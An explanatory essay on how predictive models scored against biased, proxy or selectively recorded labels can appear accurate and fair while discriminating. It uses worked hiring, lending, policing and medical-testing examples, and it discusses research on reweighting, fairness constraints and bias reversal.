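# Accuracy on biased data and accuracy in the real world: how measured performance can hide discrimination

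## How a model is tested and what "accurate" means

A predictive model is a program that uses records of earlier cases to estimate something unknown about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay or an applicant can do a job. The model is usually tested on records from the same source as its training records, with the same faults. It can therefore score well on the test and still make wrong estimates about people in practice. When the faults mostly affect one group, the model can discriminate against that group and still get a high score.

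Courts, banks, universities and employers use these models in decisions about bail, credit, admissions and hiring. How much to trust the models' scores depends on what engineers measure when they call a model accurate.

### From past decisions to a score

A hypothetical company wants software to sort job applications. It has records of 10,000 old applications. Each record contains the applicant's education, previous jobs, gaps between jobs and questionnaire answers, along with the verdict of the recruiter who read the application, "suitable" or "unsuitable". The verdict is the *label*, the recorded answer that the model has to predict. Everything else in the record is input.

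The company's engineers split the files at random. The larger part, 8,000 files, becomes the training set. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output matches the recruiters' verdicts on these files as closely as possible. The finished model gives every application a score between 0 and 1, and the company interviews applicants who score above a cut-off it chooses.

The remaining 2,000 files, which the engineers did not use for training, are the test set. The engineers give the model the inputs without the recruiter's verdicts, then count how often its decisions match those verdicts. If they match in 1,770 cases, the company's model is 88.5% accurate.

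A flexible model can memorise its training files, quirks included, and look nearly perfect on them while being useless on anyone new. Testing it on held-back files exposes this problem, but the test still compares the model's answers with verdicts from the same recruiters. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) describes the usual accuracy figure as "label alignment", the percentage of held-back cases in which the model's answer matches the known label. This figure does not measure whether any of the 2,000 applicants could actually do the job.

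*Measured accuracy* is the share of predictions that match the recorded labels in the test set. *True accuracy* is the share that match the facts those labels are meant to record, and the two can differ. The company can calculate measured accuracy in seconds, but it usually cannot calculate true accuracy because it doesn't know how the people it turned away would have done.

Suppose the recruiters were too hard on women and rejected some who would have been good at the job. This can affect the model even if gender isn't an input, because career gaps and previous jobs can indicate it. The algorithm learns that applications with signs of coming from a woman tend to be marked "unsuitable", which is true of the files. If one of the wrongly rejected women is in the test set, the engineers count the model's prediction as correct when it rejects her too, and as an error when it rightly puts her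 through. Cooper and Abrams make the general point that when labels are wrong, there are cases where "misclassification is in fact the correct thing to do".

Splitting the archive at random offers no protection, because it makes the training and test sets alike. If recruiters misjudged one in ten of the women in the archive, then roughly one in ten of the women in each set have a wrong label. A bigger archive would not help. With 200,000 test files, the company would know very precisely how often the model's outputs match its recruiters' decisions, but it would know no more than before about whether those decisions were right. To find out, it needs a separate source of evidence, such as a work trial or a second panel reading the same applications without the names. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses the term "biased ruler effect" for scoring a model against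 corrupted labels.

Test scores can still be useful, because measured accuracy equals true accuracy when the labels are right. Many records, such as whether a payment arrived or a machine broke down, are accurate enough for this. But nothing in a test set shows whether its labels are right.

Biased labels also complicate a common belief among researchers that making a model fairer must reduce its accuracy. If the labels are wrong for one group, a correction in that group's favour can lower measured accuracy while raising true accuracy. The apparent loss then comes from scoring the model against wrong labels. Cooper and Abrams go further and call the supposed trade-off tautological, because it compares fairness with a measure of accuracy that already has past unfairness built into it. That seems too strong as a general claim. It holds to the extent that the labels are wrong, and their paper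 argues about assumptions without measuring how wrong labels tend to be. When the labels are sound, a rule that forces equal outcomes can lower true accuracy too.

### How records go wrong

*Label bias* means that the recorded labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group. In Cooper and Abrams's harmless example, someone sorting photographs of dogs and cats labels the Pomeranians as cats, and a model trained on those photographs does the same. Their serious example is lending in the United States, where lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants and so labeled people who would have repaid as likely defaulters. A model trained on such records repeats the mistake, whether or not the original error was deliberate.

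Label errors that affect everyone equally are usually called noise, and they are a milder problem than label bias. To study label bias in isolation, researchers add it to the data themselves. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), for instance, flips a portion of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels in the training data to unfavourable.

A *proxy* is a recorded quantity that someone uses in place of the one that matters. Arrests stand in for offending, and an SAT score, the result of a US college admissions test, stands in for intelligence. Cooper and Abrams take the SAT example from Friedler and colleagues, who argued that the link between the thing we want and the thing we can record is looser for less privileged groups, so that the same score carries less information about them. It is a plausible story, though Cooper and Abrams note that the papers relying on it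 rarely back it with data. (People also call a zip code a proxy when it gives away an applicant's race. That is a separate problem, about what goes into the model rather than the answer it has to match.)

The boundary between a bad proxy and a biased label is blurry. An arrest record can list every arrest correctly and still be a poor measure of who broke the law. The recruiters' verdicts in the invented company are likewise an accurate record of what recruiters thought. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), an account of fairness work at Facebook, separates the two by treating the choice of label as a question outside label bias. The distinction hardly matters for the accuracy figure, because with either fault a model can agree with the record and still be wrong.

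Even when every label is correct, data can have *selection bias*, which means that the people in the data do not represent the people the model will judge. For example, a gym that surveys only its own members will overestimate how much the town exercises. If most of the company's old applicants were referred by existing staff, and the new ones answer a public advertisement, then the 88.5% mostly measures how the model does on referred applicants.

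*Selective labels* are outcomes that get recorded only for people who received a certain earlier decision. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends them the money. Its files include the people it refused, but not whether they would have repaid. The invented company would have the same problem if it tried to improve its labels. Performance after a year in the job is much closer to what it wants to know than a recruiter's opinion, but it exists only for the applicants the recruiters liked.

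### Counting right and wrong decisions

A single accuracy figure combines different kinds of mistake and different groups of people, so anyone checking for discrimination has to break it down by both. Suppose the company's test set contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women. "Positive" means the outcome the model looks for, here a suitable applicant.

| Recorded label and model's decision | Men | Women |
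|---|---|---|
| Suitable, model accepts (true positive) | 340 | 170 |
| Suitable, model rejects (false negative) | 60 | 30 |
| Unsuitable, model accepts (false positive) | 60 | 80 |
| Unsuitable, model rejects (true negative) | 540 | 720 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of people with a positive label whom the model accepts. It is 85% for both groups (340 of 400 men and 170 of 200 women). The *false positive rate* is the share of people with a negative label whom the model accepts. It is 10% for both groups (60 of 600 men and 80 of 800 women). An *error-rate gap* is a difference between groups in rates like these, and this model has none. Its decisions match the recruiters' slightly more often for women (89%) than for men (88%).

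The type of error that harms the person being assessed depends on the task. In hiring, it is usually a false negative, in which the model rejects a good candidate. In fraud detection, where a positive means suspected fraud, it is a false positive, in which the model flags an innocent person.

The hiring model in the table exactly meets Hardt and colleagues' "equality of opportunity", a fairness standard that many researchers use. In hiring, the standard requires a model to reject the same share of suitable applicants in every group. But the 720 women in the bottom row count as correct rejections only because a recruiter rejected them first. If some of them could have done the job, the model has rejected more suitable women than the table shows, and the real gap between men and women may be large.

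The *false discovery rate* is the share of accepted people whose label is negative. It is 60 out of 400 for men, or 15%, and 80 out of 250 for women, or 32%. These rates have to differ when the other error rates match, because the recruiters called 40% of the men suitable and only 20% of the women. Cooper and Abrams point to proofs that several popular definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, and this is a small example. If the recruiters were unfair to women, some of those 80 women were good hires despite their negative labels, and the false discovery rate alone could make the model look more generous to women than it was.

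Calibration, another popular check, has the same weakness. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people it scores at 0.7 have the positive label. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a predictor stayed calibrated against the biased label for one group, while its calibration against the true label worsened as the bias increased.

Two further measures do not use the labels. The *selection rate* is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, here 40% of men and 25% of women. The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the most favoured group's rate. For women, it is 25/40, or 0.625.

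A US rule of thumb for interpreting that number is the *four-fifths rule*, which comes from guidelines on employee selection that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) issued with three other federal agencies. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially worse outcome for a race, sex or ethnic group. The invented company's ratio of 0.625 is well below that threshold. The rule helps identify cases worth a closer look, but it does not settle whether an employer broke the law, which under the theory of disparate impact also depends on the employer's reasons for the practice.

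The guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both directions, mostly because of sample size. If a firm picks five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but one more woman would bring it to 0.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 50,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.9, which is above the threshold, but chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. A ratio above four-fifths can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged people from applying. A ratio below four-fifths may not count if special recruiting made the pool of minority or female applicants unusual.

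The rule's official standing is uncertain. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), though they remain in effect. OPM, the federal personnel office, has since removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. When the National Law Review reported on the EEOC's agenda, the agency had not yet issued a final rule but projected one in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Even if the guidelines are rescinded, anyone can still compute the impact ratio, which is a simple division.

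The data each measure requires matters most when checking a model. Accuracy, the true and false positive rates, the false discovery rate, error-rate gaps and calibration all need labels, so any flaws in the labels affect them. The selection rate and the impact ratio need only the decisions and a record of each person's group, so wrong labels cannot distort the calculation. The company can also calculate them for current applicants as well as from past records.

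The drawback is that a ratio of 0.625 cannot show whether the decisions were right. It could arise because recruiters misjudged women or because a smaller share of the women who happened to apply had the skills. Distinguishing these explanations requires independent knowledge of who was suitable, which is scarce. Bakalar and colleagues observe that papers on fairness often admit that their labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. They add that, without a trustworthy second source, methods for repairing labels have to assume something about how common the true outcome is in each group, which is what is in dispute.

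## When the recorded answers are wrong for one group

The harm from label bias depends partly on whether a model can predict which people the assessors misjudged. A hypothetical example shows both cases.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 are qualified. Past assessors judged everyone in A correctly, but in B they marked 200 qualified people as unqualified because they looked down on an evening college that those 200, and nobody else, had attended. The application form lists the college, so the model has that information too.

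A flexible model trained on these records learns to reject the college's graduates. It accepts 500 people from A and 300 from B, matching every label. A second model that classifies everyone correctly accepts 500 from each group, so its decisions differ from the labels in 200 cases.

| | Model that copies the records | Model that is right about everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 100% | 90% |
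| True accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| True positive rate against the labels, A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| False positive rate against the labels, A and B | 0% and 0% | 0% and 29% |
| Share of B's qualified people accepted | 60% | 100% |
| Impact ratio | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Anyone choosing by score would pick the copy. Checking for error-rate gaps would strengthen the case for it, because the copy has no gap and the correct model has a large one. The correct model accepts 200 of the 700 people in B who were labelled negative, so an auditor who trusted the labels would report that it was too lenient towards B.

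The impact ratio is the only figure in the table that both exposes the copying model and can be calculated without knowing who was really qualified. But it is only a warning. If the engineers responded by requiring equal selection rates, they could admit the 200 evening-college graduates, who would be counted as 200 errors. They could instead admit 200 of B's unqualified people, or turn away 200 qualified people from A. Measured accuracy would be 90% in all three cases, so it wouldn't help the engineers find the people the assessors wronged.

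### Mistakes that fall at random

If every qualified person in B instead ran the same risk of being marked wrongly by the assessors, the model could still distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones, but nothing on the form would show which qualified people had been marked wrongly. To get the best score, the model would have to accept all of B's qualified people or reject them all.

If the risk is 40%, 300 of the 500 keep a positive label and 200 get a wrong one. Accepting them all produces 200 apparent errors, and rejecting them all produces 300. If the risk is 60%, accepting them all produces 300 apparent errors and rejecting them all produces 200.

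| | 40% wrong, accept B's qualified | 40% wrong, reject all of B | 60% wrong, accept B's qualified | 60% wrong, reject all of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 90% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| True positive rate for B against the labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| False positive rate for B against the labels | 29% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Impact ratio | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

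At 40%, the best-scoring model is also the correct one. The wrong labels lower its score by ten points but do no other harm, although an auditor comparing false positive rates would wrongly conclude that it favours B. At 60%, the same training procedure produces a model that rejects everyone in B and scores five points higher than the correct model. Two checks detect this problem. The impact ratio is zero, and the model accepts everyone in A with a positive label but nobody in B with one. Comparing false positive rates does not detect it, because the rate is 0% in both groups.

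Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, describe this tipping point in a more general setting. They assume that even the best possible rule based on the available information is wrong about a share η (eta) of people, since no form captures everything about a person. A biased assessor then flips each positive label in B to negative with probability ν (nu), regardless of the person's other features. Among the people in B whom the best rule would accept, a share (1 − η)(1 − ν) still have a positive label. Once that share falls below one half, a model scores better on the biased labels by rejecting them all.

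The tipping point is therefore at ν = 1 − 1/(2(1 − η)), so less prejudice is needed to reach it when the prediction task is harder. If η is zero, as in the example above, the assessors have to flip half of the positive labels. If the best rule is wrong about 10% of people, they have to flip 44%, and if it is wrong about 25%, they have to flip a third.

A model trained on real data would rarely switch so suddenly. In Blum and Stangl's setup, everyone the best rule accepts is equally likely to be qualified, so they all fall below the threshold for acceptance at the same time. Real applicants vary, and the borderline ones fall below it first. This may be why *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* found sizable effects on fairness even with weak label bias, such as flipping a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels in training. In those experiments, label bias did considerably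 more harm than having too few people from the group in the data.

For B to be excluded, the model must also treat the groups differently. If the signs of being qualified were the same in both groups and the model could not tell the groups apart, then at 60% the pooled records of qualified people would hold 700 positive labels and 300 negative ones, and the model would accept everyone who was qualified. Blum and Stangl point out that if one rule were best for both groups, engineers could learn it from A's clean records. They assume instead that the best rules may differ and that the model knows, or can infer, each person's group.

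### Checks that a perfect copy always passes

The evening-college model passed the error-rate checks because it made no errors against the labels. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) sort fairness measures by whether a model that reproduced every label exactly would always satisfy them. They call a measure *bias preserving* if the model always would, and *bias transforming* if it could fail. Equality of opportunity and calibration are both bias preserving, as is any comparison of error rates, since a perfect copy has no errors to compare. *Demographic parity*, which requires groups to have equal selection rates, is bias transforming, and the evening-college model fails it.

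Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 fairness measures in a 2018 review as bias preserving. They object that engineers who adopt one of these have accepted the old decisions as a baseline, often without noticing. With a bias-transforming measure, somebody has to decide openly which differences between groups are acceptable. That decision can go wrong too. They warn that a lender that equalised approval rates with no regard to income could lend to people who cannot repay, push more of them into bankruptcy and worsen the inequality it meant to reduce.

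A fairness measure is "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces the recorded labels exactly always satisfies it. Many models don't reproduce the labels exactly, so a bias-preserving measure can still detect discrimination. With 60% of the labels wrong at random, no model could predict the assessors' individual mistakes, and comparing true positive rates, which is a bias-preserving test, did reveal the exclusion of B.

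The direction of the mistakes also affects which fairness rules hold. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) studied whether a firm that sets its cut-offs under a fairness rule using biased records still satisfies that rule when it applies them to accurate data. If assessors record qualified members of the disadvantaged group as unqualified at a constant rate, rules requiring equal selection rates or equal true positive rates still hold, but equal false positive rates do not. If assessors instead record unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified, equal selection rates and equal false positive rates still hold, but equal true positive rates generally do not. None of these rules holds in general when the inputs, such as test scores, are wrong for one group.

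One experiment used FICO credit scores, treating the recorded repayment rates as the truth and then lowering them for black borrowers. The rule limiting the gap in false positive rates could keep it below one percentage point on the original data, but the gap grew to about four points on the altered data. The other two fairness rules still worked. With no fairness rule, the cut-off that looked most profitable excluded all black borrowers, even at fairly low levels of bias.

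### Corrections and what they assume

Blum and Stangl's main result is that equality of opportunity, although bias preserving, can lead a training procedure back to the correct model. It requires the same true positive rate in both groups, measured here against the faulty labels. In the case with 60% of the labels wrong, a model that rejects everyone in B must therefore also reject everyone in A, which produces 700 apparent errors and a score of 65%. The correct model accepts all the qualified people and scores 85%, so the training procedure selects it.

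This works because random mistakes thin out B's positive labels evenly. The 200 people who still have one are a fair sample of the 500 who should. When mislabelling is the only fault in the data and B makes up a share r of the population, the correct model wins if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

The first term measures the influence of A's accurate records. The second measures the influence of B's records, and it turns negative exactly where a model without the fairness rule would start rejecting B. The fairness rule works as long as A's influence is stronger. This is always the case if B is at most a third of the population and the best model is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people, unless the assessors flip every positive label in B.

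*Equalized odds*, which also requires equal false positive rates, cannot recover the correct model here because that model's false positive rate in the example is 0% for A and 38% for B. Blum and Stangl also dismissed demographic parity, but Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, later worked out the exact conditions under which it recovers the correct model. They also showed that the conditions for equality of opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient, and that those conditions still suffice when the best rule is less reliable for some people than for others. They acknowledge that these models of bias are "simplistic" and cannot represent real historical bias truthfully.

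Requiring equal true positive rates may not help when the mistakes aren't random. In the evening college example, the requirement changes nothing because the copying model already meets it.

A second kind of correction changes how much each record counts in training. When 60% of B's qualified people are wrongly labelled negative, B has 200 positive labels and 800 negative ones, while A has 500 of each. Counting each of B's positive records four times gives B 800 of each. Among B's qualified people, the positive labels then outweigh the negative ones by 800 to 300, and a model trained on the weighted records accepts those people. Blum and Stangl prove that this works when mislabelling is the only fault in the data, and show that it can fail when some of B's records are also missing.

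Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, developed reweighting into a general method. It rests on two assumptions:

- The true labels satisfy the fairness rule that the engineers have chosen, such as equal selection rates.
- The biased labels are as close to the true ones as they can be, given how unfair they are. (Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.)

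If the rule is equal selection rates, the second assumption implies that bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for every member of the group. Suppose that factor is one quarter. A person with a true 80% chance of being qualified (odds of four to one) then gets a positive label 50% of the time, and a person with a true 50% chance gets one 20% of the time. Giving the group's positive records four times the weight of its negative ones restores the true odds. Nobody knows the factor in advance, so the algorithm searches for it by repeatedly training a model, measuring the gap in selection rates and adjusting the weights.

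No such factor could rescue the evening-college graduates. They have no positive labels at all, and four times nothing is nothing.

To test reweighting against known answers, Jiang and Nachum took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and relabelled a random 20% of the training images as "2". Measured on correct labels, ordinary training reached 88.18% accuracy, reweighting 96.16%, and training on the true labels 97.85%. Reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the researchers had steered it towards predicting "2" for 10% of images, the true share. An employer would rarely have the equivalent figure for its applicants.

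Ordinary fairness data sets do not include labels known to be correct. One such data set came from ProPublica, a US news organisation that investigated COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. On this data set, reweighting for equal selection rates cut the measured unfairness from 0.20 to 0.02 and raised the error rate from 31.5% to 35.4%. It is impossible to tell from the data whether the extra errors are real mistakes or correct predictions scored against wrong labels.

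### When the difference might be real

Both methods assume that the groups are equal in the relevant respect. Blum and Stangl assume that the same share of each group is qualified, and admit that this may not be realistic everywhere. Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels satisfy whichever fairness rule the engineers pick. A sceptic can object that selection rates sometimes differ because the groups differ, in which case a "correction" adds errors to accurate records.

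The objection is serious. If the evening college in the first example had been bad and its 200 graduates really were unqualified, the assessors would have been right about everyone, and only 300 people in B would have been qualified. The records would be the same as before, but the copying model would be correct, and the model that accepts 500 people from each group would wrongly accept 200 people from B. No calculation on those records can distinguish the two histories.

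The records in the random case also have two possible explanations. The assessors may have misjudged 60% of B's qualified people, or the form may be less informative about people in B, so that only 40% of those who look qualified on paper really are. Under the second explanation, rejecting these people is the best guess available.

Software for finding wrong labels does not solve this problem. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* adapts a technique called confident learning, which flags a label when a model trained on other parts of the data confidently predicts a different one. This works for stray errors that are inconsistent with the rest of the data, but not for the evening-college labels, because any model trained on that file learns the same bias. The paper treats its estimates as proxies unless someone has checked the labels independently. For one collection of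 skin images with a single set of expert outlines, it says that gaps between lighter and darker skin cannot be attributed to label error alone.

Even when the records are accurate, the decision-maker may have partly caused the difference they show between groups. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that sets interest rates separately from loan approvals. If the bank charges one group more, that group will find its loans harder to repay, and the bank will have helped cause the difference in its correctly recorded defaults.

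### How much error would overturn a finding

*Sensitivity analysis* means calculating how many labels would have to be wrong to change a conclusion, which is possible even when nobody knows how many are wrong. In the earlier hiring table, the model accepted 170 of the 200 women whom recruiters had called suitable, a true positive rate of 85%, the same as for men. If 50 of the 800 women marked "unsuitable" were in fact suitable, and the model accepted all 50, its actual true positive rate for women would be 220 out of 250, or 88%. If it rejected them all, the rate would be 170 out of 250, or 68%, so the equal recorded rates could hide a gap of 17 points. Just 13 such women, all rejected, would open a gap of more than five points.

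*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applied this reasoning to the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders answered that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score went on to be rearrested at about the same rate. Both sides judged the tool by rearrest, but the public cares about reoffending, which the police often miss.

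The researchers make two assumptions to keep the mathematics simple, though they call both implausible. The first is that nobody is arrested for an offence they did not commit. The second is that the records of black defendants are complete, so all the hidden reoffenders are white. The researchers show that the method also works without the second assumption. They assume nothing about which offenders escaped arrest, which makes the results cautious but the ranges wide.

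A small number of hidden reoffenders could undermine the defence of COMPAS. If they made up 4% of white defendants, calibration could fail, depending on their scores. At about 7%, it could fail whatever their scores. In a different test, which compared rearrest rates score by score, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to undermine the defence if they all scored 8 out of 10. Ruling out such extreme clustering raised the number only to 30.

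The method can also undermine a finding of unfairness. Fogliato and colleagues used records from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission to build a risk tool that appeared to overstate the risk posed by white offenders. This apparent bias would vanish if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest and had a particular mix of risk scores. If more than 6.9% had escaped arrest, the tool could be understating white offenders' risk.

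They also tested a popular explanation for the COMPAS error-rate gaps, that they follow from different rates of offending. They assumed that white defendants reoffended as often as black defendants, and that the recorded difference came from the 12% of white defendants who reoffended but were never caught. The gaps grew for most ways of dividing those people between high and low scores. In general, the true gap in the share of reoffenders the tool misses is wider than the recorded one unless the tool is better at identifying reoffenders the police didn't catch than those they did, which seems unlikely.

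These calculations show what label errors could do to a fairness finding, and so how much confidence it deserves, but they are not evidence that the errors exist. Fawkes and colleagues extended the approach to 14 standard data sets and to two other faults, outcomes missing for part of the population and policies like the bank's interest rates. Every data set had at least one of the three faults, and about 60% had all three. Demographic parity was the most robust measure, and measures based on how often a model's predictions prove right were the least robust. For many measures, realistic faults left such a wide range of possible values that an auditor could learn almost nothing from the original figure.

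Narrowing the range requires evidence from outside the records, and that evidence can support different conclusions for different offences in the same records. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited research suggesting that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. By contrast, surveys find that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

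## When outcomes are recorded only for some people

Because of selective labels, a lender's test set contains only people it judged safe enough to lend to, so it provides little information about the people it refused. An evaluation on this test set can be misleading even when every label is correct.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, examines the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. Of the accepted applicants, 169 (4.2%) defaulted. If the bank had accepted everyone, the default rate could in principle have been anywhere from 1.7%, if none of the refused applicants had defaulted, to 61%, if all of them had. Outcomes were also missing more often for new customers. They made up 40% of applicants, but the bank accepted only 6.5% of them, compared with 63.4% of existing customers, so they made up about 6% of borrowers.

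Selective labels can also make a fairness check meaningless. If a lender checks its own decisions for equality of opportunity using only the people it accepted, it will seem to have accepted 100% of suitable applicants in every group, because the data leave out everyone it refused. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap between groups on this measure is always zero when only accepted people are counted, whatever the gap among all applicants.

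### One history, two opposite errors

Medical tests create a similar problem, although a patient is sick or healthy whether or not anyone runs the test. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 sick people. Doctors test 600 patients in group A and find 180 of the sick. In group B they test only 200, mostly people with obvious symptoms, and find 100 of the sick.

| | Group A | Group B |
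|---|---|---|
| True share who are sick | 20% | 20% |
| Patients tested | 600 | 200 |
| Sick patients found | 180 | 100 |
| Sick patients missed | 20 | 100 |
| Apparent share sick, counting untested patients as healthy | 18% | 10% |
| Apparent share sick, leaving untested patients out | 30% | 50% |

Every test result in this example is correct. If the engineers count untested patients as healthy, group B looks healthier than A, and a model trained on that data would tend to pass over group B when a hospital offers extra care to the patients with the highest predicted risk. If they leave untested patients out, group B looks sicker than A, and the model would tend to favour it. Held-back records would not expose either error, because the engineers would have prepared them in the same way.

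### Counting the untested as healthy

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses the term *disparate censorship* for a difference in how often doctors test different groups. Such a difference can be reasonable if one group is at lower risk. *Undertesting* means that doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk.

Researchers often count untested patients as healthy, for instance when training models to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They do this because having clinicians read every patient's chart would be too expensive, and a model trained only on tested patients might not work for anyone else. But if doctors undertest a group, the model can wrongly learn that the group is at low risk. Doctors who follow its predictions then test the group even less, and the resulting records are used to train the next model.

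Undertesting does not always make a model worse for one group than for another. Chang and colleagues studied how well models rank sick patients above healthy ones. If two groups have the same mix of recorded features, and those features imply the same risk in both, the model ranks both groups equally well even when doctors undertest one of them. Gaps can appear when the groups differ in either respect, for example because heart attacks can cause different symptoms in women and men. Undertesting also does less damage if the patients whom doctors don't test are healthy.

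Measured differences in testing are much smaller than the one in the hypothetical example. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) matched Black and White emergency patients at two US hospitals by age, sex, main complaint and urgency score. White patients were about two percentage points more likely to get a complete blood count, while Black patients were about two points more likely to get a troponin test, which detects heart damage. The researchers could not determine which patients needed the tests.

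To count unrecorded cases, researchers need test results for everyone. UK Biobank, a large British health study, took blood from all participants when they enrolled, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared those results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Among people whose blood values were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia.

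The researchers then trained models on either the recorded diagnoses or the blood results, and used each model to choose which 10% of people without a diagnosis to test. The models trained on diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with values in the disease range. Of the anaemia models they compared, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who already had low haemoglobin, so a hospital that judged the models by later diagnoses would have chosen that one.

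These figures overstate how much disease doctors missed, because one abnormal blood value does not establish a diagnosis. When the study remeasured 452 people who had anaemia-range values at enrolment and still had no record of anaemia, only 26% were still in that range. Among people with anaemia-range values who initially had no record of anaemia, doctors recorded the condition within five years 14 percentage points more often for non-white participants than for white ones, and 11 points more often for the most deprived fifth than for the least deprived. An auditor therefore cannot assume that missing diagnoses are concentrated in the disadvantaged group.

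### Leaving the untested out

According to the slogan "bias in, bias out", a model trained on the decisions of prejudiced people will share their prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, make the main theoretical objection to it. They prove that in some circumstances, the more a decision-maker discriminated against a group, the more a model trained on the results favours that group. They call this *bias reversal*, and it depends on three conditions:

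- Outcomes exist only for people the decision-maker selected, and engineers train the model on those people alone.
- The decision-maker holds the group to a different standard. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, although it can come from misperception as well as dislike.
- The decision-maker also uses relevant information that is missing from the data.

Their main illustration is police searches. In a hypothetical version, officers encounter 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians whose recorded details are identical. In each group, 200 people act nervously, and 60 of them carry contraband. Of the other 800, 40 carry contraband, so the true rate is 10% in both groups. The officers notice nervousness but do not record it. They search every Black pedestrian but only the white pedestrians who act nervously.

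The officers find contraband in 30% of their searches of white people and 10% of their searches of Black people. A model trained on those searches would rate white pedestrians as three times as risky as Black pedestrians, and a police force that relied on it would search white pedestrians first. Searches held back from training to test the model would have the same 30% and 10% rates, so the model would appear well calibrated.

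Less extreme prejudice has a weaker effect in the same direction. When officers lower their standard for searching Black pedestrians, they add lower-risk people to the data, which lowers the model's estimate for the group. A prejudiced hiring manager produces fewer records about the group, but the result is similar. The manager hires only Black applicants who are impressive in ways the file does not show. They do well in the job, so the model predicts that other Black applicants with similar files will too. Similarly, Group B looks sicker among tested patients because doctors tested only its most obvious cases.

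The reversal would not happen if the data included everything the decision-maker knew. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) points out that a model trained only on tested patients could then learn the correct risk for each combination of recorded features, because a test reveals a patient's true condition.

Rambachan and Roth also simulated bias reversal with records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme for 2008–2013. They took stops that had led to a search and withheld the officers' stated reasons from the model. They then discarded the results of lower-risk searches, using a more lenient cut-off for white people to imitate prejudice against Black people. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. The experiment shows that bias reversal can occur in realistic records, but not that it occurred in New York, because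 they simulated the prejudice.

### When bias reversal fails

Bias reversal depends on what engineers train the model to predict. The same hypothetical searches can produce three different models:

| What the model predicts | Training data | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband | People searched | 30% | 10% |
| Whether officers search the person | Everyone | 20% | 100% |
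| Whether officers search and find contraband | Everyone | 6% | 10% |

Only the first model reverses the officers' bias. The second predicts their decisions, and the third counts everyone they did not search as carrying nothing, just as medical researchers sometimes count untested patients as healthy. Rambachan and Roth prove that the more prejudiced the officers are against a group, the more harshly the second and third kinds of model treat it. Both kinds are common. Hiring models, for example, often predict the recruiter's decision.

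Their proof also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, so it does not cover cases where officers plant or ignore evidence. It assumes that the model's inputs include each person's race or features that fully reveal it. If the features reveal race only partly, the effect can be in either direction. Rambachan and Roth add that discrimination based on stereotypes, or on less reliable judgements about one group, might produce different results.

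A model can still be unfair or inaccurate when bias reversal occurs. The theorem shows only that more past prejudice makes the model more favourable to the group than less prejudice would have. In the search example, the model overstates the risk of white pedestrians threefold. In the hiring example, its predictions for Black applicants become less accurate as the manager becomes more prejudiced. "Bias in, bias out" holds for two common ways of building a model, but it is not a universal rule.

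### Estimating the missing outcomes

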